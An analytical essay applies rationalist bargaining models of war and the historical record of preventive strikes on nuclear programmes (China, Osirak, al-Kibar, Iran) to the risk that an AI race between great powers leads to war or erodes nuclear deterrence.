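Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is costly. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Each side can then expect $50 on average from war, less the $20 cost, or $30. Any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than fighting, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

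A deal also exists if one side is much stronger. Suppose the two sides are disputing $100, war would cost each of them $20, and the stronger side has an 80 percent chance of winning. War is then worth $60 to the stronger side and nothing to the other, so both prefer any split that gives the stronger side between $60 and $100 to fighting. Relative strength affects which deals both sides would accept, but some deal always saves them the cost of war.

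To explain why a state attacks, one therefore has to show what prevents the deal as well as what the state expects to gain. Leaders may be irrational, or may let the burdens of war fall on others, and Fearon thinks both matter in practice. He finds two convincing explanations for why rational leaders acting in their country's interest would fail to reach a deal.

One reason is private information. Governments know things about their own forces that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff or keep quiet. In early 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast and a detailed explanation would have given away the plan of attack. Such misjudgements could be common with AI, which is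 harder to count than planes or missiles (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it after growing stronger. Two governments can agree completely about their current and future relative strength and still fight.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses Britain in the 1930s to distinguish wars caused by ignorance of a rival's aims from wars caused by promises that cannot be enforced. If ignorance had been the main obstacle to a settlement, Britain should have become readier to settle as it learned what Hitler wanted, but it became readier to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating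 him". A more open AI race, which Sarah Kreps favours as safer, should reduce wars of misjudgement, but it would not make an unenforceable promise more believable.

### How a power shift defeats the deal

A small model, close to Fearon's, shows how the promise fails. Two states, one declining and one rising, divide a prize worth 1 in each period, such as territory or influence over a region. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize for good, but the damage leaves the declining state worse off by c in every period, whether it wins or loses. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a later war with probability p2. It values a gain next period at only d times the same gain today, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − d) in total.

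War now is therefore worth (p1 − c)/(1 − d) to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get in this period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the model assumes, the rising state sets the terms, and it leaves the declining state only what fighting would bring, p2 − c. As long as c is below p2, the declining state does better to attack when

(p1 − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d(p2 − c)/(1 − d).

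Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, the winner of a war would keep all of it, and each state values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's (d = 0.9). The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now (p1 = 0.6), and fighting would lose it 0.2 a year (c = 0.2), so war now is worth (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.9) = 4 to it. If its chance of winning will drop to 30% next year, war will then be worth only (0.3 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and its rival will have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the rival concedes everything this year, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the declining state attacks.

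Yet both states would prefer an even split every year to war now. The split would be worth 5 to each, while war would be worth 4 to the declining state and, if the rising state suffers the same damage, 2 to the rising one. But in the second year the rising state can demand 90 percent of the prize, and the declining state will give in because fighting would bring it only the equivalent of 10 percent. Both governments can foresee this, so neither believes the promise of an even split.

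The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit now to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, the rising state would not demand them. But the declining state cannot make that commitment credible, because next year it would rather accept the worse terms than fight.

In Fearon's account, a declining state can attack a rising rival even if neither is greedy or aggressive. It attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the rival is stronger, not because it fears a later attack. Fearon sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans and endanger their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back, but it could not have bound itself to keep its word, and Fearon thinks such a promise was not worth proposing. He thinks the fear of Russia made Germany more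 willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself.

A rising state may be able to avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. European powers used to do this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some as well. The AI equivalent might be sharing models or chips.

### When an attack stops paying

In the example, a drop from 0.6 to 0.3 makes war worth far more than peace to the declining state. If its chance of winning drops only to 0.55, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 0.35/0.1 = 4.15, slightly more than war, and the two states can make a deal. The break-even point is about 0.53, so a fall of seven percentage points is enough to cause a war. That seems far too little, because great powers would then fight nearly all the time.

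The example leads to war so easily because the rising state takes everything that peace saves. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings. It gives the rising state only what that state could get by fighting, which is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 a year if the rising state also loses 0.2 a year to war damage. The declining state keeps the other 0.5, so peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 0.5/0.1 = 5.5 to it.

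| Chance of winning next year | Who sets the terms next year | War now | Peace at most | Does attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Rising state | 4 | 4.15 | No |
| 30% | Rising state | 4 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 30% | Declining state | 4 | 5.5 | No |
| 10% | Declining state | 4 | 3.7 | Yes |

When the declining state sets the terms, it attacks only if its chance of winning will drop below about 13 percent. Real negotiations probably fall somewhere between the two versions. Powell's general rule is that war comes when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. Here the prize is worth 10 in total, and fighting would get the two states 4 and 2, so peace saves 4. If the declining state's chance of winning drops to 30 percent, the rising state can secure 2.5 more in today's terms, which is less than 4, so under this rule the states avoid war. If it drops to 10 percent,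 the rising state can secure 4.3 more, which is enough to cause war.

Doubt about whether power will shift also favours peace. In the version in which the rising state sets the terms, suppose that next year will settle whether the declining state's chance of winning drops to 0.3 or stays at 0.6. If it stays, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to the declining state. If q is the probability of the drop, peace is worth up to 4.6 − 2.7q on average, and war is better only if q is above about 22 percent. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues more generally that models predict too many wars when they assume, as most do, that states know how power will shift. Real states have to estimate the shift from past and present strength.

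The calculation changes if war costs more than a state could win, as a nuclear war surely would. Suppose c is 2, meaning that war costs twice the whole prize every year. War now is then worth (0.6 − 2)/0.1 = −14, while giving up the prize forever is worth 0, so the state would never attack.

Attacking may still make sense for a government that regards domination by its rival as a disaster comparable to the war itself. Suppose it values life under the rival at −x a year, whether it loses a war or gives in. War now is then worth −14 − 4x and peace is worth at most 1 − 9x, so attacking is the better choice only if x is above 3, which means domination would have to be more than one and a half times as bad as the destruction of a nuclear war.

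Some governments might believe that AI could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage. In the extreme case, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls "trampling", the United States would use such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest doubt that the advantage is technically possible but, like Karl Mueller, think that believing in it could make a rival more likely to attack.

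Powell also traces preemptive attacks to a shift in power. If the side that strikes first has much better odds, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its rival. Suppose war destroys a fifth of what the two states are fighting over. No deal can last if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, because at least one side will always do better by attacking. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves, since leaders do not seem to have reasoned this way even in July 1914.

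States can also fight when power is not shifting, if deterring a rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, but the United States kept paying for deterrence.

### Hidden programmes and the decision to wait

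In the model, power shifts by itself, as it might through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, fast shifts instead come from deliberate military investment. If the rival can see this investment perfectly, the threat of attack deters the rising state from making it, and peace prevails. If the rising state can arm in secret, it may try to finish before its rival finds out. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

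This makes mistaken attacks likely. In the example above, a government would attack once it put the probability of a power shift above 22 percent. Even if its estimates were accurate, nearly four in five attacks at that threshold would hit a state that was not about to get stronger. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

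AI seems to fit the secretive case better than the transparent one, because outsiders can see a data centre but not what its chips are doing. AI investment is also harder to deter than a bomb programme, because a company may build the same kind of data centre to sell chatbots.

Secrecy may make governments attack too readily, but they also have a reason to wait, because attacking brings certain losses, whereas the rival's programme may fail on its own. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence. The state waits until the rival seems close to a weapon, then attacks if losing bargaining power would be worse than the war.

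In one version, the programme passes through an early and a late stage, and the observer only sometimes learns which stage it has reached. The longer the observer goes without news, the more it should suspect that the programme has reached the late stage. If an early-stage programme has a 10 percent chance each year of reaching the late stage, and a late-stage programme has a 20 percent chance each year of producing a bomb, Bas and Coe's formula puts the probability that the programme is in the late stage at 8 percent after one year without news, 26 percent after five and 36 percent after ten. An observer with a threshold of 25 percent would attack in the fifth year, although the programme would probably still be in its early stage.

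Bas and Coe also checked the pattern against 219 historical cases, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. Attacks followed about 6 percent of the estimates that put a bomb less than four years away, compared with 1.9 percent of those that put it further off. These percentages imply at most 13 attacks, so the comparison is rough. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when a bomb seemed near, but even then they usually did not attack. Iran was an exception. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) concludes that Iran's nearly complete programme invited attack rather than deterring it.

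In this model, better intelligence helps the observer catch a programme that is close to success, but it also reveals when a programme has made little progress. A reassured observer relaxes, and the rival may then complete its programme before anyone notices. Monitoring can therefore make war less likely and proliferation more likely.

The advice to wait until the last moment to attack would be hard to follow with AI, because nobody knows which step in its development would be the last before a decisive shift in power. A cautious government might attack much too early or wait too long.

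### Does the rising or the declining state start the war?

Power transition theory, which is older than the bargaining models, began with the political scientist A.F.K. Organski. In *World Politics* (1958), he argued that great powers are most likely to fight when a rising challenger draws level with the dominant state and is dissatisfied with the international order the dominant state has built. In his account, the challenger starts the war to improve its position in that order or to replace it. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980) and found that the strongest powers fought each other only when one was overtaking the other, and then only about half the time. According to the theory, overtaking is peaceful when the rising state is satisfied with the existing order. The United States, for example, was broadly content with the order Britain had built, and overtook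 Britain without a war.

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues instead that dominant states start major wars when they expect a deep and unavoidable decline, while a rising state does better to wait because its odds improve every year. The bargaining model supports him on the second point, since the rising state in it has a strong incentive to delay.

Proponents of both theories cite the First World War as evidence. Organski and Kugler describe Germany as a challenger that had caught up with Britain. Copeland describes it as Europe's strongest military power, which expected Russia to overtake it. Both descriptions are accurate, so the war doesn't show which theory is right.

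The dispute over whether rising or declining states start wars may be smaller than it seems. A rising state can start a war if the declining state refuses to concede what the rising state could now take by force. Fearon adds that a rising state may fight to show that it is stronger than others realise. In both cases, the shift in power makes a deal harder to reach, whichever side attacks first.

With AI, a state could go from rising to declining within a few years. Suppose AI raises a country's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.7, but the country expects its rival to catch up next year and bring the chance back to 0.4. Under the original assumptions, war now is worth 5 to the leader, and peace is worth at most 2.8. The leader would therefore have a motive to attack before losing its advantage. Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely in absolute terms, but they consider it more likely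 as an attempt to keep a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one.

### What the theory needs from AI

AI would cause a preventive war in this way only if it produced a large and rapid shift in power. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60 to 30 percent over ten years, by 3 points a year, instead of all at once. Even when the rising state sets the terms, it can then keep the peace throughout by leaving the declining state about 67 percent of the prize in the first year and a little less each year after that. The declining state gains by attacking only if its chance of winning would fall by more than about 7 points in a single year.

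AI that spread through the economy over decades, as Jeffrey Ding expects, would probably be slower than that speed. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might be faster. Rendall and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

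A state must also foresee the shift in power before it would attack to prevent it. Patell and Guest list three things that America's rivals might doubt: that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use it to trample them. A government that considered each of these 60 percent likely, given the ones before it, would put the probability of all three at about 22 percent. That is almost exactly the threshold in the example, so a small change in any of the three estimates could change the government's decision. Rivals might also expect to catch up later, which would give them another reason not to attack.

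Finally, the attack has to work. In the model, a war settles everything permanently, which few real wars do. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that such theories do not explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem, unless it destroys one of the states. In the example, the drop from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the present value of the declining state's future by 2.7. A limited strike with a 50 percent chance of preventing the drop is therefore worth 1.35, and one with a 10 percent chance is worth only 0.27, before subtracting losses from the strike and any retaliation.

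A strike on a data centre might destroy the chips, but the staff would still know their methods and copies of the weights could survive elsewhere. In most cases, a strike would delay the rival rather than stop it. Delaying a rival's nuclear weapons programme may only postpone the decision about whether to attack. A delay could be more useful in an AI race if the attacker has its own programme and can use the time to catch up.

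## How often have states attacked a rival's nuclear programme, and did it work?

If a strike only delays a rival, its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what the rival does in the meantime. Attacks on nuclear programmes provide the best evidence on both. Writing before the recent attacks on Iran, Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, finds more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Peacetime attacks are much rarer, and governments that considered one have more often decided against it.

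### When governments decided not to attack

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and some senior officers wanted to keep the monopoly by force. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said in September 1945 that the country should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused international control of atomic weapons. Air force generals also talked of striking first, though they stood to benefit from any strategy that needed more aircraft.

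Preventive war had more support than public statements suggested. In an article on American war planning after 1945, Gentile explains that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first conflicted with a strong American ideal. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that the idea remained influential well into the 1950s, as officials expected their nuclear lead to shrink. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Trachtenberg's work, many scholars think the impulse was weaker than he argued.

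The clearest official reasons for not attacking the Soviet Union are in *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper from 1950. *NSC 68* estimated that atomic bombing would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had reported in 1949 that even atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. *NSC 68* also argued that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and would make it hard to create a satisfactory international order afterwards.

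*Historical Trends on Preemption* treats moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason for not attacking. That aversion is hard to separate from the military reasons. In 1946 the United States had only about nine bombs, too few to win a war, and by the time it had more than a thousand, the Soviet Union could bomb Western Europe in return.

American officials made more detailed plans against China. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb so much that, one official later recalled, he mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the few facilities China had. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed such discussions as just talk. But Burr and Richelson used declassified documents to show that the planning was real in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

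In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs studied ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons plants. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes their study. That June, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission noted talk of an "accidental drop" in his diary entry on a White House meeting. The government left the passage out of its published history, according to *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (Unredacted, 2014). By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional air strikes, but it required very many sorties, which is probably why they proposed looking into a nuclear attack instead.

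Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, compared ways to attack China's nuclear facilities in April 1964. American bombers would need too many sorties to destroy the targets completely. Taiwan's air force lacked the capability, and the United States had no agents in China who could carry out an attack. A team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could badly damage a plant but not destroy it.

Johnson also doubted that a successful attack would be worthwhile. He thought it would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, and that China would probably then rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the attack would do the United States serious political harm abroad. He had already concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, so he saw less to gain by preventing them. George Rathjens,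 an arms control official, later objected that Johnson underestimated both the harm that a few bombs could do to American cities and the value of discouraging other countries from building their own.

Johnson also warned that the United States might not have found all the targets, and he was right. American analysts expected China to build a plutonium bomb and thought its reactor was at Baotou, so planners considered sending saboteurs there. The site was actually a fuel plant. China's first bomb used enriched uranium, and the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson believed was unfinished, had already begun to produce it.

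In September 1964 President Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test a bomb than to launch an unprovoked attack alone. They still hoped for joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest, and China tested its bomb on 16 October. Johnson was also weeks away from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate. Burr and Richelson do not think anyone can say how much this affected his decision.

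The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, after the two countries' troops had fought on their border. China already had a small nuclear arsenal. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if Soviet forces destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Historians have far fewer Soviet documents than American ones, so they are less certain why the Soviet Union did not attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister favoured a nuclear strike, while others warned that a few bombs would not defeat China and would start an endless war. Soviet leaders may mainly have wanted to frighten China into negotiating, and border talks did begin in October.

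In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's plutonium facilities at Yongbyon. Planners were confident that they could destroy the site, but North Korea had massed artillery within range of Seoul. According to Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas* (1997), American commanders expected a war to kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first three months. That October, the United States and North Korea instead signed an agreement that froze plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years. North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium during the freeze, however, and tested a bomb in 2006.

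### Osirak and the secret programme that followed

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the most closely studied attack on a nuclear programme. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and it was under international safeguards, but Israeli leaders feared that Iraq would secretly use it to make plutonium. Iranian aircraft had bombed the site in September 1980 and done little damage. Israeli leaders wanted to attack before the reactor started up, because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

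Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, but it pursued the bomb by another route. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists. She found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without an organised programme, and that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Within months of the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret effort to enrich uranium. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq was close to having a bomb by 1991.

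Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, said the programme grew from 400 people before the raid to 7,000 afterwards. He is a doubtful witness, since some of his claims about Iraq's later weapons work proved false, but other evidence supports his general account that the programme grew much larger.

Defenders of the raid reply that the secret programme had still not produced a bomb after almost ten years, and that Iraq might have built one sooner if it had also had a working reactor. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), Hal Brands and David Palkki use captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam already wanted nuclear weapons before the raid, as cover for a conventional war against Israel.

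Iraq's ambition therefore predated the raid, but the raid seems to have turned a hesitant and fairly visible effort into a larger, hidden one. Nobody can know whether it brought an Iraqi bomb closer, because that depends on what Saddam would have done with Osirak had Israel not bombed it.

During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but left some untouched, partly because planners did not know where they were or that they existed. International inspectors found and dismantled much of what remained. Iraq had to let them in because it had lost the war, and a single air raid would not have forced it to do so.

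### Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2007

American analysts had missed a great deal before 1991, so after the secret programme was discovered they tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. In October 2002 they concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a bomb by the end of the decade. The head of the IAEA reported in March 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revival. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later.

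American investigators then searched Iraq for more than a year and concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, so the war had no programme to delay. He had encouraged suspicion by cooperating grudgingly with inspectors, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have dangerous weapons. The war killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and nearly 4,500 American soldiers.

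In Syria the intelligence was much better. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, which showed a nearly finished reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. The Israeli prime minister asked President Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies agreed that it was a reactor, but they had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme because they had not found a plant for separating plutonium. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but declined because he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country.

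In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's only nuclear reactor. Israel kept quiet about the raid, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and nobody has found evidence that it built another reactor. This is the clearest success among the attacks, but the raid may not be the only reason Syria didn't rebuild, because it had relied on North Korean help to build the first reactor and a civil war began less than four years after the attack.

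### Sabotage and war against Iran

Iran was a harder target because it had many nuclear facilities, some of them underground. The first major attack was Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. The attackers must have known the plant's equipment in great detail. Journalists have traced the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

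Stuxnet probably broke about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Estimates of how long it delayed the nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years. The lower estimates seem more plausible, because Iran replaced the machines within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran also improved its computer security and expanded its own hacking forces.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iran openly. They knew a good deal about its uranium because inspectors had been measuring it. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Its intentions were less clear. The American intelligence chief had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, while Israel said it had evidence of recent weapons work.

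Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June American aircraft dropped 14 very heavy bombs on the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a few at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June.

The strikes heavily damaged Iran's enrichment plants. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, but the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer check where its most dangerous material, the uranium enriched to 60 percent, was. The attackers therefore knew less about that material than they had before the strikes.

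On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel began a wider war on Iran. This was too soon to check whether the first strikes had delayed the programme by a year or two. Iran retaliated against targets that included data centres. Monitoring was still stalled in November, so outsiders could not reliably tell how much of the programme survived or how quickly Iran could rebuild it.

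Diplomacy had earlier delayed Iran's programme for longer than eight months. Under an agreement signed in 2015, Iran gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. It kept to the main limits until 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. This comparison somewhat understates the value of force, since sanctions and the threat of an attack helped persuade Iran to negotiate.

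### When do states attack?

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every case they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically which conditions made such cases more likely.

States were most likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme when the two had fought before, when the rival was highly authoritarian, or when their foreign policies diverged. Israel, for example, did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants even though relations were poor. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the fact that the two countries had not fought a major war.

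Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of violent conflict as Fuhrmann and Kreps. The estimate is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be a chance result if the statistical model is right. Rerunning the analysis did not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps had identified the right cases.

In a 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenged the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. They found that states would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. This seems to conflict with the documents on China and with India's behaviour in the 1980s. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but her government called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann notes that Indian officials were worried about condemnation.

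The evidence may conflict partly because attacks that states seriously considered are studied together with attacks they carried out. When a government plans an attack and then drops it for fear of retaliation, the case is evidence both that threats make states think about attacking and that retaliation deters them. The cases below suggest that retaliation matters most when it would be catastrophic.

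| Target | How it could hit back | What the attacker had to destroy | Smallest useful attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Overrun Western Europe | Scattered and largely unknown sites | Atomic war | No attack |
| China, 1963–64 | Strike Taiwan and American bases | Several sites, some misidentified | Many bomber sorties | No attack |
| China, 1969 | Fight a long war, perhaps with nuclear weapons | Several sites and a small arsenal | Large air strike | No attack |
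| North Korea, 1994 | Shell Seoul | One main site | One air strike | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Little, while at war with Iran | One reactor | One air raid | Reactor destroyed |
| Syria, 2007 | Fire missiles at Israel | One reactor | One air raid | Reactor destroyed |
| Iran, about 2009–10 | Hack or use allied militias | Centrifuges at one main plant | Malicious code | Short delay at most plants' normal pace |
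| Iran, 2025 | Fire missiles at Israel and American bases | Several sites, some deep underground | Days of air strikes | Heavy damage, then a second war |

North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon was very similar to the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar that Israel destroyed in 2007. The United States could have destroyed the Yongbyon reactor in 1994 with a similarly small strike, but North Korea could have devastated Seoul in retaliation. Iran could also do serious harm, but its missiles did not deter Israel or the United States from attacking in 2025, when its air defences and its allies in Lebanon and Syria were much weaker than they had been two years earlier.

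No state has made a peacetime attack on the nuclear programme of a country that already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came closest in 1969. This is probably the part of the record most relevant to the risk of an attack between the United States and China over AI, since both have nuclear arsenals.

Attackers also did best when they knew of one essential building and could destroy it in a single operation. Where the programme was spread over several sites, they needed a much larger attack and were less sure that it would work. A small operation makes it easier for both sides to avoid a war, especially if the attacker says nothing, as Israel did after bombing Syria. A frontier AI programme spread over several data centres would be more like Iran's nuclear programme than Syria's.

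### How far can the record be trusted?

The few cases mostly involve the same countries. Iraq was the target in 1980, 1981, 1991, 1993 and 1998, and it attacked Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant several times during their war in the 1980s. Israel or the United States has carried out nearly all the attacks since then. These attacks partly reflect the same few rivalries and leaders, even though a statistical study may count them as separate events. The finding about authoritarian targets, for example, could depend heavily on the cases involving Saddam Hussein.

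Governments also choose when to attack. Israel bombed Osirak and al-Kibar when it expected to succeed with tolerable consequences, and the United States held back from attacking China because it lacked that confidence. The success of the actual raids is therefore weak evidence of how well the rejected ones would have gone. The Chinese case suggests that at least some would have gone badly, because American planners were wrong about which plant mattered most.

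The record of attacks that governments considered is also uneven. Historians know a great deal about American deliberations in 1964 from the archives, but most Soviet, Israeli and Pakistani deliberations remain secret. Some of the known plans were probably never serious, and there may be others that never come to light.

The number of attacks does not show how much the threat of attack has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because governments that never started a programme for fear of a strike were never attacked. Other governments may instead have concluded that they should build in secret and finish quickly, since North Korea now has the bomb and Iraq, Syria and Iran do not.

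## Could a lead in AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Fear of retaliation is probably one reason no state has made a peacetime attack on the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed country. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. As long as the United States, Russia and China all have this capability, none of them can safely conquer another, even with far better AI. The fear behind a transition war over AI is that a large enough lead would remove this protection.

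Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the winner of the AGI race will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that every country is in danger if AGI breaks it, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

### The case for dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks such a lead could be as decisive as that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had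 equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. If AI rapidly improved itself, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

The Gulf War is a poor guide to whether a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition could lose one tank for every hundred it destroyed and still win easily, but an attacker that failed to destroy even one in a hundred of its enemy's nuclear missiles could lose a city.

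Hendrycks and colleagues are more tentative, saying that AI might produce a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, pinpoint mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Any of these could help a state towards a "strategic monopoly", their term for a decisive strategic advantage that upends the nuclear balance. Patell and Guest note that such an advantage requires the attacker to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level. That level need not be zero, and how much harm is acceptable is a political judgement.

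There are four proposed ways for a state with a lead in AI to overcome nuclear deterrence. It could destroy its rival's weapons before launch, cut the rival's leaders off from them, shoot down whatever the rival launches, or grow so rich that the weapons no longer matter. James Fearon examines all four in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and thinks none would work reliably.

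### Finding and destroying every weapon

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might help find them. It could combine faint signals from sonar, from the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and from tiny wakes that satellites might detect. But covering the oceans could take millions of sensors, some of them in waters the rival patrols. The rival could also jam the sensors or fool them by playing recorded submarine noise underwater.

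Mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying missiles, look more exposed. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than human analysts can study, and AI is good at finding patterns in images. An attacker could use nuclear warheads to cover the whole area where a truck might be, so it would not need the truck's exact position. If AI halved that area, the attacker would need about half as many warheads.

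Here too, the defender has inexpensive countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads, building decoys or driving its launchers faster. In open country, a launcher that doubles its speed could be anywhere in four times the area by the time a missile arrives. Fearon adds that states can keep bombers in the air, hide spare weapons, or move submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies. A commander can also choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, so that no AI could know the choice in advance.

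The attacker's main difficulty is having to succeed against all of these weapons at once. Suppose a rival has 200 separate targets, such as silos, launchers and submarines, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each. Its chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

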